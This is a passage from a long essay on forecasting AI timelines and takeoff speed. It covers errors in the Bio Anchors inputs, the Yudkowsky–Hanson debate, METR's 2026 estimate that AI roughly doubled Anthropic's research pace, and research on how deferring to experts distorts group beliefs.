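The table has four rows because the figure of 3.6 is a little suspicious. Alexander gives it both as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and as Epoch's estimate of the growth in physical computation alone. Crox himself put the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold and the measured growth at about 12-fold. With either pair of numbers, the error makes a difference of a decade or more.

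Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match the 2012 program halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that researchers make faster progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than they would on transformative AI, so she assumed a halving time of two to three years.

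Tripling efficiency every year means halving the computation needed about every seven and a half months. The rate of progress in Cotra's source was about half the rate later seen at the frontier, and she cautiously assumed roughly half of that. Alexander explains the source's lower rate by saying that matching a 2012 program had become an easy task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

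Davidson used Cotra's slow rate for his main forecast even though he had a better number. He wrote in his report for Open Philanthropy that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in quality every one to two years, but that he followed Bio Anchors in assuming two and a half. He called this conservative and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer and speed up takeoff. Elsewhere in the report, when he estimated the time from AGI to superintelligence, he wrote that AI software was already doubling roughly once a year.

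This is a measured case of one source's error spreading. Two long reports gave medians of 2052 and 2043, and both medians depended on the same guess about algorithms. A reader in 2023 who didn't know this might reasonably have thought that the second report partly confirmed the first. Davidson told readers where the number came from and which way it was likely to be wrong, but people who passed on "about three years" for takeoff mostly left that out.

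The error affects takeoff speed as well as timelines. Davidson estimated that takeoff would last eight years without any help from AI, assuming growth of half an order of magnitude a year. At 10.7-fold a year, which is slightly more than one order of magnitude, it would last about four. Davidson had also run his full model with a much lower training requirement, centred on 10^31 FLOP, which cut the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7 and moved the median date for full automation to 2034. If AI is coming sooner because it needs less computation than Cotra thought, Davidson's framework implies a faster takeoff than the one people usually quote from it.

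The corrected rate isn't certain either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of threefold to fourfold improvement a year, from Epoch, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei offered his as a guess and may well have known Epoch's, so the three estimates may not be independent. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold improvement a year by tracking the least computation any developer needed to match an existing AI ability. One reader objected that most of that result comes from a few models trained with unusually large amounts of computation.

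### Did the method fail, or only one input?

Alexander thinks the history of Bio Anchors is encouraging. He writes that Cotra's forecast would still look prescient six years later if she had got one or two growth rates right. He points out that Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got a forecast of AGI in about 2030.

But the growth rates account for only about half of that change, moving the date in Crox's version from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also estimated that the AI of late 2024 could do around 2.5% of AI research tasks and worked forward from there. This lowered the estimated computation needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. It also meant extrapolating from what AI can already do instead of using the comparison with brains that gave Bio Anchors its name.

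In a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, one writer argued that the method itself had failed. The writer compared Bio Anchors to a Fermi estimate, in which someone multiplies several rough guesses and hopes the errors partly cancel. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer off by a factor of less than five. But a single guess with no connection to reality ruins the answer, and the writer thought Cotra had made such guesses. For instance, nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in her evolution anchor, and it's hard to see how their nervous systems are relevant to building an AI.

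Alexander had answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that dropping them barely changes the result. The LessWrong writer imagined an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to aliens who share their technology. A prime minister wouldn't be reassured to hear that these cancel out, because he would start to doubt the other 80% of the forecast.

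The reply also argued that Yudkowsky had been right to expect surprises that a projection of training compute would miss. From 2024, developers made large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander agrees that the pace changed in 2024 but doesn't think this was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

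Davidson's report, published in January 2023, supports Alexander here. In a section on trading training computation for thinking time, Davidson cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimated that this kind of trade could bring full automation about five years closer. So a forecasting model based on computation could include longer reasoning, and Davidson included it before longer reasoning became important.

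The anchors are harder to defend. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander later passed on an objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated how far AI falls short of the brain's efficiency partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, though AI algorithms changed enormously over that time. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

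The method's approach to projecting growth in effective compute has held up when researchers use the right rates. Nothing has confirmed its use of biology to estimate how much compute is needed, and the forecasts that now look best don't rely on that estimate.

The LessWrong writer concluded that Cotra had been wrong and Yudkowsky right. This is fair about the direction of the error in timelines. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that 2050 was too late, and few people who follow the subject closely would now disagree. But he gave no date, so nobody can say how accurate he was. His reason was that researchers would find some quite different method before the 2050s, but so far the existing method has instead improved faster than Cotra assumed. Her forecast of an economy growing by 20% or 30% a year is still open.

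Kokotajlo has a better claim to have won, since he had put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Other readers had also spotted the weak input, including the blogger nostalgebraist, who warned that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, so anyone who adopted her median of 2052 in 2020 and never checked back was deferring to a view she had given up.

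### The 2008 predictions

Frontier AI in 2026 does not resemble Yudkowsky's brain in a box in a basement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the AI chips shipped by one supplier, Broadcom, in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of two million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that does roughly 10^15 operations per second, which is also the figure Cotra started from for a human brain, so by that crude measure Broadcom shipped the equivalent of two million brains in three months.

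This is strong evidence against the idea that the first very capable AI would be cheap to build, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's suspicion that a mind could run on a desktop computer. Developers have found an expensive way to build capable AI, and if algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, the computation needed for a given ability will fall about 59,000-fold in ten years. By then, however, the companies with the data centres will have had that ability for most of the decade, which isn't the situation Yudkowsky described.

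AI has also had large economic effects without any sudden jump. Epoch AI (2026) reported that AI companies' revenues reached tens of billions of dollars a year in 2025, and that a single data centre could cost a comparable amount. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for.

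These revenues are still small compared with what a takeoff would bring. Davidson estimated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to the world economy to have automated 1% of cognitive tasks. Revenue understates what AI is worth to its users, but the totals for 2025 suggest that AI was then nowhere near automating 20% of cognitive tasks, the point from which Davidson measures takeoff.

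One commenter on LessWrong thought the investment boom favoured a gradual takeoff over a sudden one by only about 2 to 1, because people who expect a sudden takeoff have made few firm predictions about the years before it. On that estimate, a reader who was 90% sure of a sudden takeoff should still be 82% sure. But the commenter gave only about a 3% chance to the literal version of that view, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from nothing much to superintelligence in under two weeks. Readers who expected a small team to do this have more to revise than readers who concluded from the debate only that AI capabilities would jump at some point.

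Hanson's record is also mixed. Progress has depended heavily on hardware, as he argued, and rivals copy each other quickly. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek's R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, came close to American models that were only months old. Modern AI also learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his view that a mind's content matters more than its design. But Hanson admired a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, and he expected brain emulations to come first. On both points, Yudkowsky's faith in general learning methods was closer to what happened.

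| Claim from the 2008 debate and its sequel | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A small team on cheap hardware gets there first | Yudkowsky | Strongly against |
| A human-level mind could run on a desktop computer | Yudkowsky | Untested |
| General methods beat hand-built knowledge | Yudkowsky | Right |
| Self-improvement either dies out or runs away | Yudkowsky | Untested |
| More computing power drives most progress | Hanson | Mostly right |
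| No project gets far ahead of all the others | Hanson | Right so far |
| Brain emulations probably come first | Hanson | Looks wrong |

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% and Christiano at 8%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal.

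Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had. Under Bayesian weighting, a reader who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight and Christiano one-third. That is a real but small advantage from a single question. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and anyone who had said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky by more than he beat Christiano.

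The bet was mainly about how soon AI would reach a particular level in one subject, so it is evidence about the pace of progress more than about takeoff. The steps leading to that level fit Christiano's view better than the result does. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold. Progress was faster than either man expected, but a slightly worse system came first, as Christiano had said it usually would.

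### AI that speeds up AI research

In February 2026, Alexander wrote that self-improvement had "barely begun to have effects", but this was out of date nine months later. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

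METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

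The answer depends heavily on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. The one-line description of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but does not specify the tasks.

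METR was confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR also thought that other factors played a larger part in late 2025, so Alexander's remark may have been close to the truth when he made it.

People outside Anthropic can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Someone who believes that AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic is therefore mostly deferring to METR, though METR had access that no other outsider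 did.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

Some of the reaction came from people whose forecasts had shaped the earlier debate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for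 comments, so if either repeats her conclusion, it isn't a separate finding.

Some well-informed people had expected much less. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) Mowshowitz estimates that METR's result puts events several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

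### Which takeoff views this favours

These measurements fit the gradual view better than the 2008 scenario. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of research and speeds it up well before it can do everything. In the simplest version, where AI finishes its share of the work instantly, that share would have to be a little under 40% to produce the part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. The acceleration also gave METR and Anthropic months of warning.

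Most people couldn't see the warning, though. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for one step up and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding models the company hadn't released. Yudkowsky's argument always depended on the rest of the world being slow to notice, and that part looks stronger now than it did when companies released their best models quickly.

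The speed-up at Anthropic could also matter for Hanson's side of the debate. If AI speeds up rivals' research much less, Anthropic could get far ahead of them, which Hanson thought unlikely. METR's assessment can't settle this, because METR looked inside only one company. Its figure is lower, at 1.4, when other developers' models are included. This might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the company's apparent acceleration isn't real.

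Forecasts of how long a takeoff will last also remain untested, because a doubled pace of research could lead to very different futures. If research stays twice as fast, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace also doubles every six months, they will bring about 22 years' worth. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a one-year average isn't enough to tell which path Anthropic is on. So Yudkowsky may still be right that self-improvement must either die out or run away.

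Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement "one of the biggest blank spots" in his thinking. In *My AI Opinions*, he says he mostly defers on timelines to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Christiano, who did most to popularize the gradual view, is also worried about the near future. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that Christiano went on a podcast in November to warn that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year.

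Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2030, output would have to start growing at about 19% a year almost immediately, and current growth is nowhere near that. If AI research accelerates sharply before the economy catches up, his definition could class the takeoff as fast even though people inside the AI companies had watched it coming.

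## Ways of deferring that do less damage

Anyone outside Anthropic who wants to know whether AI is speeding up the company's research has to rely on METR, and most people will also rely on someone else to explain what METR's findings mean for takeoff. Telling them to stop deferring wouldn't help. Several writers have instead suggested habits that make it easier to see where a view came from, or that lead fewer people to adopt the same view through deference.

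### Naming the source

Clarke warned that everyone's knowledge of timelines might come from the same ten people. As a remedy, he suggested that people without a view of their own say whom they defer to and how, and that anyone who asks for a timeline also ask how the other person arrived at it. In one of his sample answers, the speaker has put their own numbers into Bio Anchors after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but can't say whether they accept all the assumptions. Another speaker uses Cotra's timelines because she seems to have thought about the question most. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to trust.

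In an invented example, Nadia starts out thinking that a takeoff of more than a year is as likely as a shorter one. Ines, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Farah each tell her there is an 80% chance that it will last more than a year. Ines and Farah worked this out separately, from different evidence, while Ben and Chloe copied Ines, and Dev copied Ben. Nadia should multiply her odds of a longer takeoff by four for each of the two independent estimates and ignore the three copies.

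| What Nadia hears | Sources she counts | Chance of a takeoff over a year | The same, after Ines withdraws her figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, no sources | 5 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Sources from everyone except Ben | 3 | 98.5% | 94% |
| Sources from everyone | 2 | 94% | 80% |

If Ines finds a mistake and withdraws her figure, four of the five opinions lose their support. Nadia can respond properly only if she knows that. Even if only Ben doesn't say where his view came from, Nadia will count Ines's work twice, because she can't connect him or Dev to Ines.

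Cotra provided a real example, about timelines. Around the end of 2024 she wrote that she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She thought they understood the important arguments about as well as she did and had much more experience with the latest AI. This mattered to others because she was one of the people forum users deferred to most in Clarke's survey. Someone averaging her timeline with Greenblatt's could now see that they were partly counting him twice.

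In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris proposed applying the same habit to the steps of an argument. Mathematicians who use the proof checker Lean can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and Lean will provisionally accept it and check the rest. Shlegeris recommends knowing where the "sorrys" are in one's own beliefs. His first argument for working on AI safety was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and that nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it. He later saw that this argument left out takeoff speed. If AI becomes as capable as dozens of people well before it becomes as capable as all of humanity, it is less clear that superintelligence would lead to extinction. He still thinks the conclusion was right, but someone who hasn't noticed the missing step won't realize that an argument about takeoff should affect their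 view of the danger.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher at MIRI, writes in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) that people leave out their sources partly because sources are hard to keep track of and partly because they want to sound smart. He would like open deference to be less respectable than original work but more respectable than pretending not to defer. A commenter on another of his essays worried that people would stop giving arguments if they could just name someone. Benson-Tilsen agreed that, where possible, people should say what actually caused their belief and then give the best argument they know.

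### Do listeners use the information?

Nadia knew how to use her friends' disclosures, but real listeners may not. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that people failed to distinguish agreement among several sources from repetition of a single one. A replication published in 2023 failed to reproduce the result, so people may be better at this than the 2019 study suggested.

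Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), tested the effect of more repetition. They showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops that each named an expert. Some participants saw a different expert in every post, and others saw the same expert endorse the crops repeatedly. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups over the first few posts. As the number of supporting posts grew to ten, it kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment with posts against the crops produced a similar pattern.

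So people at first counted the same expert more than once, even though they could see the name, but later stopped. Connor Desai and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to separate experts. In another, people did so only when the researchers strongly emphasized that the sources were independent. Some participants took repetition as a sign that the expert was especially credible. A newcomer who keeps hearing Cotra's name might reason the same way.

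Deference seems to do less damage when people emphasize whose estimate they are repeating. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found that many people double count related signals, although most of them could do the necessary arithmetic. They had trouble noticing the problem and thinking it through. Their beliefs changed a great deal when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying independent signals. Saying "this is Cotra's number, so don't count me separately" will therefore probably work better than mentioning Cotra in passing. None of these experiments involved AI forecasts, and forum users who already worry about double counting may need less help than the average participant.

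### Speaking from your own view

People who disclose their deference still give an estimate that includes it. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks people should generally base the estimates they give on their own understanding alone. He made this argument while explaining why he gives almost no weight to superforecasters' views on AI. He argues that if everyone keeps adjusting to everyone else, they produce fewer new ideas, set off cascades, and end up with vaguer beliefs than the people they got them from. He accepts that people's stated views would be less accurate on average, but he expects listeners to learn more from them.

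A group could learn more from less accurate people. Suppose four forecasters estimate how many months takeoff will last, and the true answer is 24. They speak in turn, and each gives the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the answers they have heard so far.

| | Own estimate | Estimate after listening |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 10 | 10 |
| Second speaker | 20 | 15 |
| Third speaker | 30 | 21 |
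| Fourth speaker | 40 | 28 |
| Group average | 25 | 18.5 |
| Typical individual error | 10 | 7.4 |

Listening to earlier speakers makes individual guesses more accurate but the group average less accurate. The first speaker's low guess pulls down the later guesses, so the high ones no longer cancel it out. If the group speaks in the opposite order, the average is about 31.5, which is also worse than 25.

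Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings. The site recorded whether users looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. Those who looked gave less weight to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts got better, but the consensus got worse.

Users might look at other people's forecasts mainly when they know little, so Da and Huang also ran an experiment. They hid those forecasts from randomly chosen users, collected a blind forecast from each, then revealed the others' forecasts and let the users revise. The average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised one for ten of the 13 companies in the pilot, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. This convinced Estimize to hide the consensus from all its forecasters starting in November 2015.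 According to WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), a university summary of the work, the Estimize crowd beat Wall Street's consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates and 64% of the time when they couldn't.

Da and Huang also looked at influential users, such as those whose forecasts other people viewed most. These users were no more accurate than anyone else, but people relied less on their own information after seeing an influential user's forecast. When an influential user was too optimistic, the error tended to remain in the final consensus.

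This is the best available test of Larsen's trade-off, but Estimize users may work for a company or buy its products, so they can know things that Wall Street doesn't. Most people with views on takeoff, by contrast, have read the same few essays and looked at the same charts. One critic of Larsen similarly argued that a person's social circle influences which objections they look for and which evidence they take seriously, even when they think they are reasoning alone. If a hundred people's errors are strongly correlated for this reason, asking them to stop deferring will add only a few independent opinions.

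The same critic suggested arguing from one's own view while acting partly on everyone else's. Greenblatt did something like the first half of this in the comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, where he gave probabilities close to his non-deferring view to avoid cascades. A reader who wants to combine several forecasters' estimates can use such a number, but someone who plans to act on Greenblatt's forecast alone would do better with the one that includes what he has learned from others. The simplest solution is to publish both estimates, which Benson-Tilsen recommends to anyone who adjusts a probability because of other people's opinions.

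### Choosing what to work out for yourself

A borrowed number also gets out of date. Benson-Tilsen pointed out in *Dangers of deference* (September 2022) that people who adopt someone else's view don't get the details that produced it, so they can't tell how new evidence should change it. For example, someone who had read Davidson's report could see that faster algorithmic progress would shorten his estimate of a three-year takeoff, but someone who had only heard "three years" would have had to wait for Davidson or another expert to say so.

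People who defer can also copy views that nobody holds. Benson-Tilsen warns against inferring what a respected person believes from what they do, or from what they say for public relations. He thinks people should keep such guesses separate from testimony, and give substantial weight to what they can see for themselves when making decisions.

No one can investigate everything, and a commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggested that researchers defer mostly about what is worth looking into. When someone the commenter trusts is confident of something surprising, the commenter makes a note to investigate it instead of adopting the conclusion. In the case of takeoff, researchers would read about the feedback loop because Yudkowsky considers it decisive, and then judge it independently. They would still form separate judgements about the loop, but if everyone took Yudkowsky's advice on what to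 read, they might all overlook the same alternatives.

For the questions that remain, Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests saying what would make you stop deferring to someone. Someone who relies on Davidson for takeoff speed might say that she would reconsider if his estimate of the computation needed turned out to be badly wrong. Another suggestion is to argue from a weaker claim that you can defend yourself. A campaigner who wants governments to prepare for a fast takeoff may only need to show that nobody can rule one out, not that one is likely.

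He also suggests sending critics to the person you defer to. Someone who trusts Carol on a subject can tell a critic to debate Carol, and promise to change their mind if her position turns out to be wrong. Newcomers then don't have to defend positions from a 700-page debate they haven't read, and objections go to the person best able to answer them. But Carol may be busy or may never have asked for followers, and Benson-Tilsen concedes that holding her to a higher standard is awkward in that case.

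Nobody has tested these tools together, but Benson-Tilsen spent years mentoring newcomers to AI safety and saw many of them ask established people at workshops what was important. He writes that he never worked out how to make them understand that they were adopting an existing consensus.

### The exchange with Wei Dai

In *The problem of graceful deference* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen gives an example from his own career. If someone had asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would have said that it might help people understand what kinds of agents are possible and how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, it seemed interesting, and he knew mathematics. He could then have added the longer explanation, which he also believed.

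He believes that deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. He thinks researchers could have avoided this while deferring just as much, if they had said they were deferring. Others would then have known that they were hearing Yudkowsky's view rather than a consensus.

Benson-Tilsen sees the same thing happening with timelines. He writes that most of the resources for reducing AI risk go to work that presumes AGI will arrive within a decade. He considers this consensus somewhat overconfident and somewhat unreal, because many of the people in it are repeating each other. He would rather they named the one or two people they rely on, so that he could criticize those people's arguments. He doesn't say how many are repeating others, and Clarke's survey is too old and too rough to tell us. Evidence from 2026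 has made a short timeline easier to defend, but it doesn't show how many people had their own reasons for expecting one in 2025.

In the replies, Wei Dai challenged Benson-Tilsen's description of Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on AI risk and listed what he considered obvious mistakes by Yudkowsky. One was the belief that a small team could win the race to build AI while also doing the extra work of making it safe. This belief is close to the picture of takeoff that Yudkowsky defended in 2008. Another was overestimating how fast researchers would make progress on decision theory, which they are still far from solving about sixteen years later. Dai had argued against these views at the time. He thought anyone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on such questions first.

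Benson-Tilsen answered that each question was hard enough to take up a career, and that he certainly couldn't have mastered them all when just starting out. Dai asked why Yudkowsky had managed it from scratch at a similar age, when later researchers couldn't even with his writings to build on. Dai also suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had failed to separate the two.

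Benson-Tilsen said he wasn't defending deference to Yudkowsky. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less and to become experts on key questions, even if it took great effort. He argued that deference had gone badly even though people had chosen the best person available to defer to, and that they will keep deferring, so they need ways to limit the harm. Dai acknowledged partly misreading the essay, but noted that it did say researchers only had to disclose their deference.

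Dai is right about this example. If twenty researchers say they work on decision theory because Yudkowsky does, a funder can see that all twenty relied on one judgement and may decide to fund something else. This is useful, but until somebody acts on it, all twenty are still working on decision theory. Disclosure prevents double counting much more directly than it prevents a shared mistake. Someone about to spend ten years on a project also has time to spend a few months checking whether it is likely to help, and Dai's published objections would have been a place to start.

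But Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody could have checked everything. One researcher might have examined whether a small team could win, and another whether decision theory mattered, but each would have had to trust the other. His list of unsolved problems includes the fact that it often isn't worth one person's time to investigate a question just to stop deferring on it, even when the whole group would benefit.

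### The cost of deferring too little

Pressure to think independently can also do harm. Neel Nanda gives an example in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), which he wrote while he was a researcher at Anthropic. When he entered the field, he heard that he needed to form his own view of the problem. He thought this meant he had to settle, before he graduated, whether AI risk was real and which research would help. Smart people disagreed about both questions, and the task made him so anxious that he almost gave up on the field.

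Nanda doubts that working things out alone usually leads to more accurate beliefs, since he can easily find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a question for longer. Individual users of Estimize made better forecasts when they could see what others thought, which gives him some support. Nanda compares forming a good independent view to doing a PhD, which takes several years, and thinks the question of whether AGI threatens human existence is harder than most thesis topics. He sees better reasons than accuracy for trying to form one, such as staying motivated and doing good research. He forms his own views as well as he can, keeps them separate from his all-things-considered beliefs, and relies mostly on the all-things-considered beliefs for big decisions.

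He also advises people to ask whether an expert would find out about their own mistakes. Mathematicians learn whether their proofs work, so he defers to them more readily than to moral philosophers. Takeoff is a poor subject for deference by that test, but a newcomer who works alone gets no more feedback than the experts and has read less.

Deferring can also protect people from arguments they can't assess. A commenter on *The problem of graceful deference* imagined Charlie Brown with a computer-checked proof that Lucy won't pull the football away this time. Experts have found no holes in the proof. The commenter thought Charlie Brown should still refuse to kick, because he has been wrong every time before. Someone who reads a brilliant case for a two-week takeoff and can't find the flaw may be equally right to keep planning for several possibilities.

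A person can defer openly and still forecast well, as Cotra did. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for his podcast, she placed third out of 413 people in a contest to forecast AI developments. The contest wasn't about takeoff, and nobody knows how she would have done without deferring. She is also far from typical, because she had spent years on the subject and could explain why she trusted the people she deferred to.

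A strong norm of independence also gives people a reason to pretend they reached their views on their own. Shlegeris wanted to avoid both a culture where people are too embarrassed to admit that they don't find an accepted argument convincing and one where they look foolish for believing something because they trust the person who said it. Someone who faces both pressures will do best socially by holding the accepted view and claiming to have worked it out alone. This misleads everyone else, who will then count one opinion many times.

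One of Benson-Tilsen's former mentees described the first pressure in a reply to *Tools for deferring gracefully*. The mentee had known they were deferring and hadn't really approved of it, but did it anyway because friends and grantmakers rewarded it and selection favored it. The mentee wrote that people who openly disagreed had to be ready to argue their whole case from scratch to anyone who asked, while people who agreed with the consensus didn't. A reply to the mentee agreed that the situation was bad and added that it stops many of the tools from working, at least for a person who uses them alone.
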